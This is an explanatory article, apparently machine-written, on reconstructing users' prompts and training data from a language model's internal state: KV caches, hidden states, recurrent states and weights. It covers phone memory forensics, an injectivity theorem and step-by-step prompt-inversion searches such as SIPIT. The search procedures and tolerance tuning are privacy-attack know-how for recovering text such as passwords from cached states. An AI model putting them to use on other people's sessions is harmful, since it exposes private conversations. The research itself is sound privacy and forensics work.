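# Reconstructing what an AI system has seen from its internal state

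## What is reconstructed, and from which internal state

Reconstruction means working backwards from the numbers inside an AI system to what the system took in earlier, such as text a user typed an hour ago or documents its developer trained it on. The systems are mostly large language models, programs that process text and predict what comes next. Some intermediate results of their calculations stay in memory after the text itself has gone. These results are useful to criminal investigators, to researchers who want to check what a model had been told when it acted, and to anyone who wants to read other people's chats.

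Suppose the police seize a phone whose owner has deleted a chat with a language model. The model runs entirely on the device, so no company's servers hold a log. *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, by Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues, studies this situation in ten Android apps. In one of them, IRIS, a block of the model's working memory grew from 7.71 to 19.48 megabytes as the conversation went on. When the researchers pressed the "new chat" button, the app dropped its pointer to the block (the record of where it is stored), but the values remained in memory.

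Their tool recovered the conversation from a list of integers the app had also left behind, rather than by decoding that block. Each integer stands for a fragment of text, and the model file on the phone contains the dictionary for turning the integers back into words. The tool recovered every fragment inside the model's context window, the stretch of recent text the model can use, and on average 38% of the older fragments that had dropped out of it. The 38% figure comes from the paper's app-by-app results, and its abstract gives different figures for the older fragments.

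Reconstruction is much harder without the integers. The investigator then has megabytes of numbers that the model computed from the conversation, but no text. Commercial services store such numbers. OpenAI's documentation, for example, describes a cache that holds the computed numbers, "not the tokens themselves".

### A sentence on its way through a model

A program called a tokenizer cuts a sentence such as "The meeting moved to Friday" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word is one token, this sentence has five. The tokenizer then replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) uses one model with a vocabulary of 32,000 entries and another with about 128,000.

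The model replaces each token number with a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the five vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, has 36 layers. Each layer updates every vector, mixing in information from the vectors to its left but never from those to its right. A token's place in the sequence is its position, and the vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state, or activation. Five positions and 36 layers give 180 hidden states for this sentence.

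By the upper layers, the hidden state at "Friday" also contains information about "meeting" and "moved", and the model uses the top layer's state at that position to pick the next token. The hidden state at "The" contains information only about "The", because no words come before it. An investigator who has the states at all five positions can reconstruct the text word by word, but one who has only the last state must recover all five words from a single vector.

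The mixing happens through attention. At each layer the model multiplies every position's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It scores the query at "Friday" against the key at every position so far, turns the scores into proportions, and adds up the values in those proportions. The model will use the first five keys and values again when it processes a sixth token, so it keeps them in a store called the KV cache, which grows by the same amount with every token. *MEMENTO* (2026) puts the amount at 144 kilobytes for Qwen3-8B, which works out as 36 layers, eight sets of keys and values per layer, 128 numbers in each key and each value, and two bytes per number. The five words therefore take up 720 kilobytes in the cache, compared with 27 bytes as plain text.

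Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) stress in *Shadow in the Cache* that each entry in this cache belongs to one token, so anyone who reads the cache already knows how many tokens there were and in what order they came.

Long conversations make the cache enormous, and many recent models do without most of it. In these hybrid models, the majority of layers keep a recurrent state, a set of matrices whose size never changes. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixChain*, describe the update as a decay followed by a correction. In the simplest case it looks like this:

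$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t u_t^{\top}$$

Here $S_t$ is the matrix after token $t$, and $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old matrix is kept. The last term writes in the new token, where $k_t$ is its key and $u_t$ is the information to store under that key. In several current designs, $u_t$ is a correction, the difference between the token's value and what the matrix would already have returned for that key. "Meeting" and "Friday" both go into the same cells, on top of whatever came before, rather than into separate slots.

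*Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (Shin, 2026) gives the sizes of the cache and recurrent state in Qwen3.5-4B, which has 32 layers. Eight layers use ordinary attention, and their cache grows by 16,384 numbers per token. The other 24 together hold a recurrent state of about 12.6 million numbers, however long the text is. The cache reaches that size at 768 tokens, which is more than a page of English. At 100,000 tokens it holds 1.6 billion numbers, about 130 times as many as the recurrent state.

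All this arithmetic uses the weights, which are the numbers that training has fixed. They include the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and the vectors for the vocabulary. The weights don't change when the model processes the sentence.

### How long each state lasts, and who holds it

Hidden states are the shortest-lived kind of internal state, because a model normally discards them once later layers have used them. To obtain them, someone must arrange to save them during the run or have access to a point where one machine passes them to another. Running the model on the same text again would reproduce them, but that requires already having the text.

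The KV cache lasts at least until the reply is finished, and usually longer because providers reuse it when the next request begins with the same text. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page gives a minimum lifetime of five minutes, or an hour at a higher price. For OpenAI's newer models, the minimum is 30 minutes, with a 12-hour option, and the documented maximum is 24 hours. On the phones that Xu and colleagues examined, the cache stayed until a new conversation overwrote it, as long as the app kept running.

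Anthropic's page also describes zero data retention, an arrangement that excludes some models. Under it, the company does not store prompts or replies, but it keeps the KV cache and cryptographic hashes of the cached content in memory until the entry expires. During those minutes, this internal state may be the provider's most complete record of the conversation.

A recurrent layer overwrites its state with each new token. Serving software saves copies of earlier states because a user may edit an earlier message, which sends the model back to that point. The software can cut a KV cache off there, but it cannot recover an earlier recurrent state from a later one, so it stores checkpoints along the way. Wang and colleagues put one checkpoint at about 75 megabytes for Qwen3.8-27B and 222 for Kimi K3. Checkpoints preserve earlier moments of a session, which is useful to an investigator, but they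 are so large that few are kept. In one test of a coding agent, a task had an average of 49 points that the software might need to return to. The best existing caching system that Wang and colleagues tried kept 86 checkpoints across 128 active sessions, fewer than one per session.

Weights stay the same from one session to the next and last as long as anyone keeps a copy. Only the developer and perhaps its cloud partners have copies of a closed commercial model's weights, while anyone can keep a copy of an open model's. Kimi, for example, announced that it would release the full weights of K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, by July 27, 2026.

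Most reconstruction requires both the model's weights and the internal state of a particular session. Outsiders can get the weights if they are open, but the session state is held by whoever runs the model. In a commercial service that is the provider, though Luo and colleagues also point to the owner of the hardware. Some services run the model inside a protected enclave, a part of the machine that even its owner cannot look into. The cache is often too big to stay in the enclave, so the service moves it out, and Luo and colleagues write that services almost always leave it unencrypted. OpenAI's documentation mentions encrypted storage, so this may not be true of the largest providers.

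Some observers need less than a full copy of the internal state. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers one observer who sees a small, noisy selection of the numbers in a recurrent state, and another who sees none of them and reads only the power draw of a shared graphics chip while someone else's model runs in another partition.

### Two targets

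Evidence of what a model read in training is in its weights, while evidence of what it read in the current session is in its hidden states, KV cache or recurrent state. Weights do not change during a chat, so they can't reveal what somebody typed yesterday unless the developer has since trained on it. The model uses its weights to compute the session states, so those states depend on the weights as well as the input. But only the input changes from one session to the next, and an investigator can hope to recover it from these states.

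In 2024 the Hamburg data protection commissioner argued that a language model's parameters are not personal data, because training turns documents into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou and colleagues reply that, whether or not this is true of parameters, the argument does not apply to the hidden states a model computes while it is being used. They call these states "the prompt in disguise" and want the same legal duties to apply to them as to the user's text.

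### What counts as success

The strictest standard is recovering the exact text, with every token correct and in order. Luo and colleagues aim for this because prompts contain information such as login credentials, and a nearly correct password is useless. A looser standard is recovering the approximate content. By that standard, "The appointment is now at the end of the week" would count as a reconstruction of the example sentence, though the two share almost no words.

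The target of reconstruction is often a single fact, such as that the day was Friday. Fu and colleagues try to recover such facts, the private rules an application gives its model about how to answer, and personal attributes such as the user's age. Recovering an attribute differs from recovering part of the text, because the text may never state it, and even someone with the whole chat would then have to guess. Always guessing the most common age group would be right fairly often, so Fu and colleagues count a disclosure only when predictions about new people are more accurate than a baseline that uses only the labels from the fitting stage.

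Two further grades of reconstruction apply to training data, and neither produces any text. Membership is whether a text the investigator already has was in the training set. Order of training is which of two texts, or two batches of data, the model was trained on first.

Xu and colleagues loaded the recovered cache into a fresh copy of the model and questioned it. On average, it recalled 46 of the notes they had planted in the chat, while the original window still held 27. In a separate test, they asked 150 questions about things nobody had mentioned, and the model invented answers to 26 of them. The original sessions produced the same number of invented answers, which is good evidence that the copy was faithful. Xu and colleagues also take this match as grounds for treating the revived session's replies as credible evidence. But an investigator wants to know what the suspect typed, and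 the model made up answers to about one in six questions about things absent from the chat. Its replies are therefore approximate content at best, until something else confirms them.

### The names of the methods

Retrodiction is the general term for inferring past inputs or past training from a system's present state. *Retrodicting Chaotic Systems* (Dingle, Hamzi and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example that doesn't involve a language model. Applying the rule $x \mapsto 4x(1-x)$ three times to 0.35 gives 0.91, then 0.3276, then 0.88111296. Someone who knows the rule and sees only the last number can work backwards, but each step back has two possible answers. For example, 0.35 and 0.65 both lead to 0.91. Three steps back leave eight candidates for the starting number, or three bits of uncertainty. Exact retrodiction means identifying the true starting number, and approximate retrodiction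 means estimating roughly where the series began.

If the rule had been injective, meaning that it never maps two different inputs to the same output, there would have been only one candidate. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that ordinary transformers, the standard design for language models, are almost surely injective.

Security researchers use two narrower terms. Model inversion means reconstructing inputs or training examples from a model's outputs, hidden states or weights. Membership inference means deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data. Work on both began outside language models. Fredrikson and colleagues inferred patients' genetic markers from a drug-dosing model in 2014, and Shokri and colleagues described membership inference against machine-learning classifiers in 2017.

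A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a single property of the text from hidden states, such as whether it mentions a weekday. An inverter is a model trained to turn hidden states back into the text that produced them. Its output can be fluent but wrong, so it needs testing.

The re-run check tests a reconstruction by feeding the reconstructed text to the same model and comparing the resulting state with the observed one. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example with a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, and a hidden text "a b". Running each token alone shows that only a reproduces the first observed state, and running each token after a shows that only b reproduces the second. The comparison requires the model's weights and some tolerance for rounding. It cannot be used for membership, because there is no session state to compare against.

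| Internal state | Normal lifetime | What an investigator can seek | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at every position | Moments, unless someone saves them | Exact text; content; facts and attributes | A tap inside the running model or its pipeline; the weights, for a re-run check |
| One hidden state, usually the last | Moments, unless someone saves it | Content; facts and attributes; in principle exact text | The same tap, plus a trained probe or inverter, or the weights to test guesses |
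| KV cache | The session, then minutes to a day in commercial caches | Exact text; content; a revived session that answers questions | A copy from memory or storage, and the weights |
| Recurrent state | One token, or longer as a checkpoint | Facts, rules and attributes; approximate content | All or part of the state or a checkpoint, the model, and labelled examples from other sessions |
| Weights | As long as anyone keeps a copy | Membership; training examples; order of training | The weights, or for some tests only the model's outputs; for membership, the candidate text |

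## How much of the past an internal state can hold

A computation loses information about its input whenever a step gives the same result for two different inputs. An AND gate, a basic circuit that outputs 1 only when both of its input bits are 1, outputs 0 for the other three combinations. Later steps can't recover which of the three produced a 0 unless a copy of the inputs survives elsewhere. A language model performs billions of arithmetic steps for each token, and many of them merge values in this way, so a prompt is recoverable only if the differences that one step erases survive in another part of the state.

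### Erasure and saved history

Rolf Landauer linked this merging to heat in 1961. Bennett (2011) explains in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that the laws of physics never turn two distinct states of the world into one, so when a computer merges two of its logical states, the difference between them has to go somewhere else, usually into the surroundings as heat. Erasing a random bit at room temperature releases at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. Once the difference has left the memory, an investigator with only a copy of the memory cannot recover it.

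Computers don't have to erase information, though. *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (Bennett, 1973) describes a machine that carries out a calculation while recording every intermediate result, copies the answer onto blank tape, and then runs the calculation backwards, which clears the intermediate results one at a time. It finishes with the answer and the original input.

Bennett points out in his later notes that erasing one of two identical copies is reversible, because the remaining copy determines what the other contained. Likewise, an app that deletes the text of a conversation but leaves the KV cache in memory may have destroyed no information, provided the cache still determines the text. Unlike a recurrent state, the cache is a kind of saved history.

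A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, puts a limit on everything an investigator might do with a state afterwards. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Y$ the state computed from it, and $Z$ anything that a program computes from $Y$ without further access to $X$. Then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I(X;Y)$, the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. The inequality holds inside the model too. The states at all positions in layer 20 contain no more information about the prompt than those in layer 19. It also holds for an inverter. If an inverter turns one hidden state into three fluent paragraphs, whatever the state does not contain comes from the inverter's own training, whether it happens to be right or wrong.

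Prior knowledge of this kind can still reduce uncertainty about the past when more computation cannot. The three-step example from Dingle and colleagues left eight candidates for the starting number, or three bits of uncertainty. They assume that the starting number was simple and rank the candidates accordingly. Only two of the eight, 0.35 and 0.65, are short decimals, so the assumption leaves one bit. Their ranking helps for some rules but not others.

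### Networks that run backwards

Most modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction $F(x)$ to their input $x$ to give $y = x + F(x)$. Suppose $F$ squares its input. Then $x = 1$ gives $y = 1 + 1 = 2$, and $x = -2$ gives $y = -2 + 4 = 2$, so the output does not determine the input.

Gomez, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *The Reversible Residual Network*, avoid this by splitting the input into two halves and updating them in turn:

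$$y_1 = x_1 + F(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2 + G(y_1)$$

Let $F$ and $G$ both square their inputs, and let $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -2$. Then $y_1 = 1 + 4 = 5$ and $y_2 = -2 + 25 = 23$. Going backwards, $x_2 = 23 - 5^2 = -2$, and then $x_1 = 5 - (-2)^2 = 1$. Squaring loses the minus sign, but the sign can be recovered because the block only adds to each half an amount that can be recomputed from the other half. $F$ and $G$ can be any functions, including complete attention layers.

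Reversible networks were designed to save memory. Training normally requires storing the hidden states of every layer, but a reversible network can recompute them from the top layer. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, the reversible network of Gomez and colleagues had an error rate of 23.10%, compared with 23.01% for a similar ordinary network. Recomputing the hidden states increased the computation by between a third and a half.

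Reversible language models now exist as well. Gal, Eliasof and colleagues (2025), in *Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning*, compute each layer from the two before it. In the simplest version,

$$p_{\ell+1} = p_{\ell-1} + 2h\,f(p_\ell)$$

where $p_\ell$ is the set of hidden states at layer $\ell$, $f$ is an ordinary transformer block and $h$ is a fixed step size. Anyone with two neighbouring layers can subtract to find the one below. They trained models of 124 and 772 million parameters from scratch, with prediction losses close to those of ordinary models. They also converted existing models. A converted version of SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, scored 49.0% on a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 50.4% before. *RevFFN* (2025) uses two coupled halves, much like the squaring example, in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token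 through only a few of its many sub-networks. Shravan (2026), in *Reversible Foundations*, trained reversible mixture-of-experts models with 5, 9 and about 119 billion parameters.

If a model's layers can be run backwards, someone with the upper-layer states at every position could in principle recover the vectors that entered the model and look up the token for each one. This inversion runs down through the layers, so it does not recover a whole prompt from the state at a single position.

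The reversal also has to be exact. Shravan had to switch off dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, because the backward pass cannot reproduce random choices. Rounding also causes errors. If a computer keeps four significant digits, adding 100 to 0.004 gives 100.0, and subtracting 100 again gives zero. Gomez and colleagues found that such errors were noticeable in their network, though too small to harm training. *On Exact Bit-level Reversible Transformers Without Changing Architectures* (2024) describes a transformer that recovers every bit by storing extra information to make up for the rounding, a small-scale form of Bennett's saved history. One version stores two bits per number per block.

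### The theorem on ordinary transformers

Most language models use ordinary residual blocks, which can merge inputs, as can other parts of a transformer. Layer normalisation, for example, rescales each vector to a standard size and so largely discards its original length. Nikolaou and colleagues nevertheless prove that whole models almost surely keep different prompts apart. This is possible because a prompt is a sequence of tokens from a finite list, so only a finite number of inputs can occur, whereas the examples of merging allow any vector as input.

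Suppose the squaring block has an adjustable weight $\theta$, so that $y = x + \theta x^2$, and the only allowed inputs are 1 and $-2$. The outputs are $1 + \theta$ and $-2 + 4\theta$, which are equal only if $\theta$ is exactly 1. If $\theta$ is picked at random from a continuous range, the outputs are "almost surely" different, which means that they could be equal but the probability of this is zero.

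The theorem is about decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right type described in the previous section. It assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, at least one attention head in each block, and components that are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The developer draws the initial weights at random from a distribution with a density, such as a bell curve, and then takes a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Write $r(s;\theta_T)$ for the top-layer hidden state at the last token of prompt $s$, after $T$ steps. Then, with probability one,

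$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all prompts $s$ and $s'$ up to the maximum length.

The first step of the proof is to show that the squared distance between the last-token states of two given prompts is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so is the square root in layer normalisation, because a small constant keeps its input above zero. Sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic, and a transformer is a composition of such functions.

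Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. To rule out the first case, Nikolaou and colleagues need only one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different internal states. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, they switch off everything except the token and position vectors, which differ between the prompts. If the prompts differ earlier, they set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first mismatch. Collisions between these two prompts therefore occupy no volume in the space of weights. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the collisions for all pairs together also occupy no volume, and the probability that random initial weights produce a collision is zero.

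Gradient descent is not random, so training could conceivably move the weights to a collision. Suppose the loss in the toy example is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$, which is lowest at the collision. Each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from 1 by $1 - \eta$. With $\eta = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and a start at 3, $\theta$ goes to 2, 1.5, 1.25 and so on, but never reaches 1. With $\eta = 1$, it would reach 1 in a single step from any starting point. Nikolaou and colleagues show that steps smaller than 1 do not cause this kind of collapse. For almost all weights, a step stretches or bends the surrounding region without flattening it, so the weights still have a density after any finite number of steps and still miss the collisions. The argument also covers training on small batches, in any order.

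One weakness of the theorem is that it gives no minimum distance between states. In the toy example, after 50 steps, $\theta$ differs from 1 by about $2 \times 10^{-15}$, and the two outputs differ from each other by about $5 \times 10^{-15}$. A 16-bit format would store both outputs as the same number.

Real training also departs from the assumptions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer separately and to other smooth training methods such as Adam, but its proof does not cover models trained with gradient clipping or low-precision weight updates, both of which are common. A mixture-of-experts model violates the smoothness assumption, since a tiny change in the weights can send a token to a different sub-network and make its state jump. Hybrid models have blocks without attention heads, so the theorem as written does not cover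 them. One can also create a collision on purpose by giving two vocabulary entries the same vector. The theorem is therefore a good reason to expect distinct states in the models people run, but the remaining evidence has to come from measurement.

### Looking for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large text collections and Python code, and ran them through six models. They then compared the last-token states for every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs. They counted two states as colliding if the distance between them was below $10^{-6}$, and found no collisions at any layer.

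| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

In a second test, the researchers took the ten prompts whose states were closest to others, added every token in the vocabulary to each one, and compared all the resulting states for each prompt. They found no collisions in either GPT-2 Small or Gemma 3-1B. The paper reports more than 343 billion pairs per model, but that number fits only Gemma. GPT-2 Small's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives about 12.6 billion.

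These are big numbers, but harder pairs exist. In the exhaustive test, the two prompts always differ in their last token, whose vector feeds directly into the last state. Two long contracts that differ in a single digit on page one would be harder to tell apart, and a random sample of 100,000 prompts contains few pairs like that. Von Strauss measured how far the state moves per changed token in the pairs where it moves least. This distance tended to shrink as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, especially in the larger models, although no states collided.

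Rounding could also cause collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 8 and 4 bits and again found none, but the models still computed their states at higher precision. When von Strauss rounded the states themselves in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 8-bit rounding caused no collisions, but 4-bit rounding caused 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers.

von Strauss also gives a condition under which rounding is safe. Two states stay distinct as long as each of them moves by less than half the distance between them. If the rounding step is $\delta$, no number moves by more than $\delta/2$, and a vector of $d$ numbers moves by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. The states of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 numbers, so $\sqrt{d}$ is 64. With a smallest distance of 0.620, any step below about 0.0097 is safe. Larger steps may or may not cause a collision. Someone who stores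 or copies states can use this to estimate how much precision they can give up before different prompts start to look the same.

### Counting the bits

Counting alone shows that some long prompts must produce the same hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, one hidden state is 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, that makes 65,536 bits, so the state can take at most $2^{65,536}$ different values. The vocabulary has 128,256 entries, so specifying one token takes $\log_2 128{,}256 \approx 16.97$ bits. Beyond about 3,860 tokens (65,536 / 16.97), there are more possible prompts than possible states. The model accepts prompts of about 131,000 tokens, which need 34 times as many bits as the state has.

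This does not contradict the theorem, which treats weights and states as real numbers. A real number has unlimited digits, so a single one can encode a text of any length. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, which can make different values identical. If it kept three decimal places, for example, 0.12341 and 0.12342 would both become 0.123. Two long prompts can therefore have different states in the mathematical model but identical states in the machine. The counting argument doesn't identify any such pair, and the tests are no evidence against the argument, because 100,000 prompts are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts.

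But nearly all of the prompts in this count are gibberish, and an investigator is usually looking for ordinary text, which is much more predictable. The larger reversible model that Gal and colleagues trained had a loss of 2.62 on web text, or about 3.8 bits per token. For a reader who can predict text that well, 65,536 bits are enough to specify about 17,000 tokens on average. This is a best case because it assumes that the model spreads ordinary texts evenly over all possible states, which it isn't trained to do.

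The limit on how much a state can hold matters only for states of fixed size. A KV cache grows with the text, and Qwen3-8B's uses about 1.2 million bits per token, though fewer than 20 bits are enough to identify which token in the vocabulary it is.

The limit does apply to a recurrent state, but Qwen3.5-4B's state holds 12.6 million numbers at 16 bits each, which could in principle distinguish prompts of nearly 12 million tokens. Decay is likely to cause losses long before that. If each update keeps 95% of the old state, a token's contribution shrinks to about 0.00004 of its original size after 200 more tokens. Rounding to three digits then removes it from any cell whose other contents are near 1. Real models vary the decay from token to token, and a later section describes experiments that measure what survives.

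### Present but hard to find

A state can determine a prompt without anyone being able to work out which prompt it is. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) separates several meanings of "invertible". Typical language models are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, because their components map different inputs to the same output. All of these models are invertible if only a restricted set of inputs counts. The paper adopts a more practical definition, which requires that finding the inverse and running it both be computationally feasible for a given set of inputs.

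An internal state can contain enough information to identify a prompt even when finding that prompt is impractical. Suppose an investigator has only the last state of a 20-token prompt. Llama's vocabulary allows about $10^{102}$ prompts of that length, far too many to try. With the states at all 20 positions, the investigator can test one token at a time, which takes at most 2.6 million trials. The SIPIT algorithm, covered in the next section, needs far fewer. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for the last state alone to future work.

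In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) study a related case, in which the evidence is a model's output. They told a model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it write 10,000 number sequences that never mention animals. They prove that, with unlimited data and under mild conditions, the instruction that produced the sequences fits them better than any other. In principle, the sequences therefore identify the instruction, but finding it means searching through all possible texts, and they do not know how to do that exactly.

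An approximate search recovered an instruction that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, though not the original wording. Seven other search methods, adapted from earlier work, never found the right animal. On a scale where lower is better, the true instructions averaged 0.410 and the recovered ones 0.437. The true instruction would have scored better if the search had found it, so the search was at fault for missing the original wording. One of the failed methods reached 0.452 with gibberish, so a fairly good score does not prove that a reconstruction has the right content.

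Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not the cause when a probe or an inverter fails. That is a fair reading of their evidence for short prompts and full-precision states, and it makes a failed probe weak evidence that something was missing from the model's input. But it doesn't show that the model could use everything in its state. Two prompts whose first-layer states are 0.001 apart count as distinct, even if every later layer processes them alike.

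### Why the weights are a different matter

The theorem shows that, for fixed weights, a state determines the prompt. It does not establish whether the trained weights determine the training data, because in that case the starting weights and training method are fixed and the data varies.

Different data can give identical weights. A simple example is a model with one weight $\theta$, whose training examples are numbers and whose loss on example $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. Gradient descent on a batch moves $\theta$ towards the batch's average. The batches {1, 3} and {0, 4} both average 2, so they produce the same weight, and no method can tell from it which one the developer used. A language model's gradients are far more complicated, and it may be rare for different texts to give identical weights. But its training also averages gradients over each batch, so the order of examples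 within a batch affects the weights only through rounding.

The last step of the proof might seem to help, since it shows that a training step is locally reversible for almost all weights. In the toy model, someone who knows that the batch average was $m$ can recover the old weight from the new one:

$$\theta_{\text{old}} = \frac{\theta_{\text{new}} - \eta m}{1 - \eta}$$

But the formula requires the batch average, which is part of what the investigator is trying to find. Running training backwards recovers earlier weights only when the investigator has both the later weights and the data, so it can't recover the data from the weights.

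Storage capacity is also a much tighter limit on recovering training data from a model's weights than on recovering prompts. The 8 billion weights of Llama-3.1-8B take up about 128 billion bits at 16 bits each, and Meta trained the model on roughly 15 trillion tokens. Even at 3.8 bits per token, the training text comes to about 57 trillion bits, more than 400 times what the weights can hold.

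## Recovering the exact input from the states at every position

An investigator who has the hidden states at every position of a session can recover the input from left to right, testing candidates for one token at a time. Each state has to identify only one token, so its limited space is not a problem here. GPT-2 Small, an open model from 2019 that researchers still use for tests, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a 20-token prompt takes at most about one million trials.

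In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) used this search against services in which an outside company runs the model on scrambled hidden states. Five months later, Nikolaou and colleagues published their own version, SIPIT, with a proof that it works.

### The procedure

The investigator first has to work out which model produced the states, at which layer, and at what numerical precision. The length of the vectors narrows down the model, since GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers per state and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096. Luo and colleagues point out that an open model's licence may require services built on it to disclose which model they use, and that fingerprinting techniques can identify some undisclosed models. Precision matters because a provider may run the same model with 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit weights, and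 each version produces slightly different states.

The layer is easier to find because running a single token through the model gives its state at every layer, and the investigator can compare the first observed state with all of them. Many models also put the same start marker in front of every text. The investigator then knows what the first state should be before recovering anything, and a mismatch means the model, layer or precision is wrong.

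The search is simple enough to do by hand in a toy model. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the model assigns them the numbers 1, 2 and 4. The state at each position is the token's own number plus half the average of the earlier tokens' numbers. The hidden text is "c a b", and the investigator sees only the states 4, 3 and 3.25.

| Position | Text so far | State if a | State if b | State if c | Observed | Accepted token |
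|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (none) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | c |
| 2 | c | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 | a |
| 3 | c a | 2.25 | 3.25 | 5.25 | 3.25 | b |

The candidates' states change from row to row because they depend on the text so far. Recovering the input takes at most nine trials here, and at most $T|V|$ in general, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Trying the tokens in alphabetical order and stopping at each match takes six.

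The last step is to apply the re-run check to the whole text, at every position at once. If states from more than one layer are available, it's best to search with one layer and check with another. The search picks tokens for their fit to the first layer, so a good fit there is weaker evidence than a good fit at the second.

### How close a match has to be

Even with the right text and the right model, recomputed states rarely match the original ones to the last digit. A graphics chip adds long lists of numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and rounding makes the order matter. For example, if each result is rounded to three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost in the rounding. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Thomas and colleagues also list differences in hardware and software settings as causes of mismatches,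 and an outsider may not know these details.

The search therefore accepts a token if its state lies within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the observed one. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between the states of any two candidate tokens at that position, given the text so far, and let $e$ be the error in the observed state. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the search accepts the right token, and only that one, if

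$$\|e\| \le \varepsilon < \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta$$

If the error in a state is less than half the distance from the right candidate to its nearest neighbour, the right candidate is still the closest. In the toy model, the closest candidates are always 1 apart, so an error below 0.5 does not change which candidate is closest.

For GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues measured the smallest gap between the states produced by 1,000 possible next tokens and averaged it over 100 prompts. The average was 1.85 at the first layer and 4.64 at the last, so the search should tolerate errors of up to about half those values, or 0.92 and 2.32. If each of the 768 numbers in a state is off by 0.01, the total error is $0.01 \times \sqrt{768} \approx 0.28$, which is within both limits. If each is off by 0.05, the total error is 1.39, which is within the limit at the last layer but too large to guarantee recovery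 at the first. The true limits are lower because the full vocabulary has 50 times as many tokens, and therefore closer pairs, and because some prompts have smaller gaps than the average.

An investigator can measure the gap only for the prefix recovered so far. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest starting with a small tolerance and raising it only if no token passes, or setting it from states whose text is known. Thomas and colleagues tuned the tolerance on 50 prompts with known text, then tested it on 1,000 others of up to 50 tokens. On Gemma-2-2B-IT, they recovered every prompt perfectly from each of six layers. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they recovered every prompt from the four earlier layers, 99.9% from layer 21 and 99.7% from layer 26.

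The few errors came from a shortcut. To avoid trying half the vocabulary at each position, Thomas and colleagues used a language model to rank the tokens by how likely they were to come next, then tried them in that order and stopped at the first one within the tolerance. This cut the average to about 100 trials per token, and the time for a 50-token prompt from many hours to about two minutes. But when the text contained something unexpected, such as a stray line break or an accidental repetition like "the price price was high", a wrong token sometimes ranked above the correct one and was accepted. Searching the whole vocabulary for the smallest error would usually have found the correct token, and is probably worth the extra hours for a short, important text.

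### SIPIT and its tests

SIPIT's method for ordering the candidates does not depend on the text being predictable. It puts an adjustable vector in place of the unknown token and calculates which way to move it to bring the model's state closer to the observed one. After each move, it tests the untried token whose own vector is nearest to the adjusted one. If that token fails, SIPIT moves the vector again.

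Nikolaou and colleagues tried this on 100 prompts of 20 tokens, of which 90% were meaningful sentences and the rest random tokens. SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states at one layer, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Testing the vocabulary in random order also recovered every token but took 3,890 seconds. HardPrompts, an older gradient method, took 6,133 seconds and recovered none of the prompts, but it was a weak baseline because its designers built it to find prompts that match images, and Nikolaou and colleagues had to adapt it.

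The method also recovered 150 longer prompts of 100 tokens each without an error. A third came from GPT-2's training data, a third from Wikipedia, and a third were random tokens. The random prompts were the fastest to recover, at 107 seconds compared with 146 for the training data. Handling random tokens well is an advantage over ranking tokens by likelihood, because language models rank the tokens in passwords and account numbers as unlikely.

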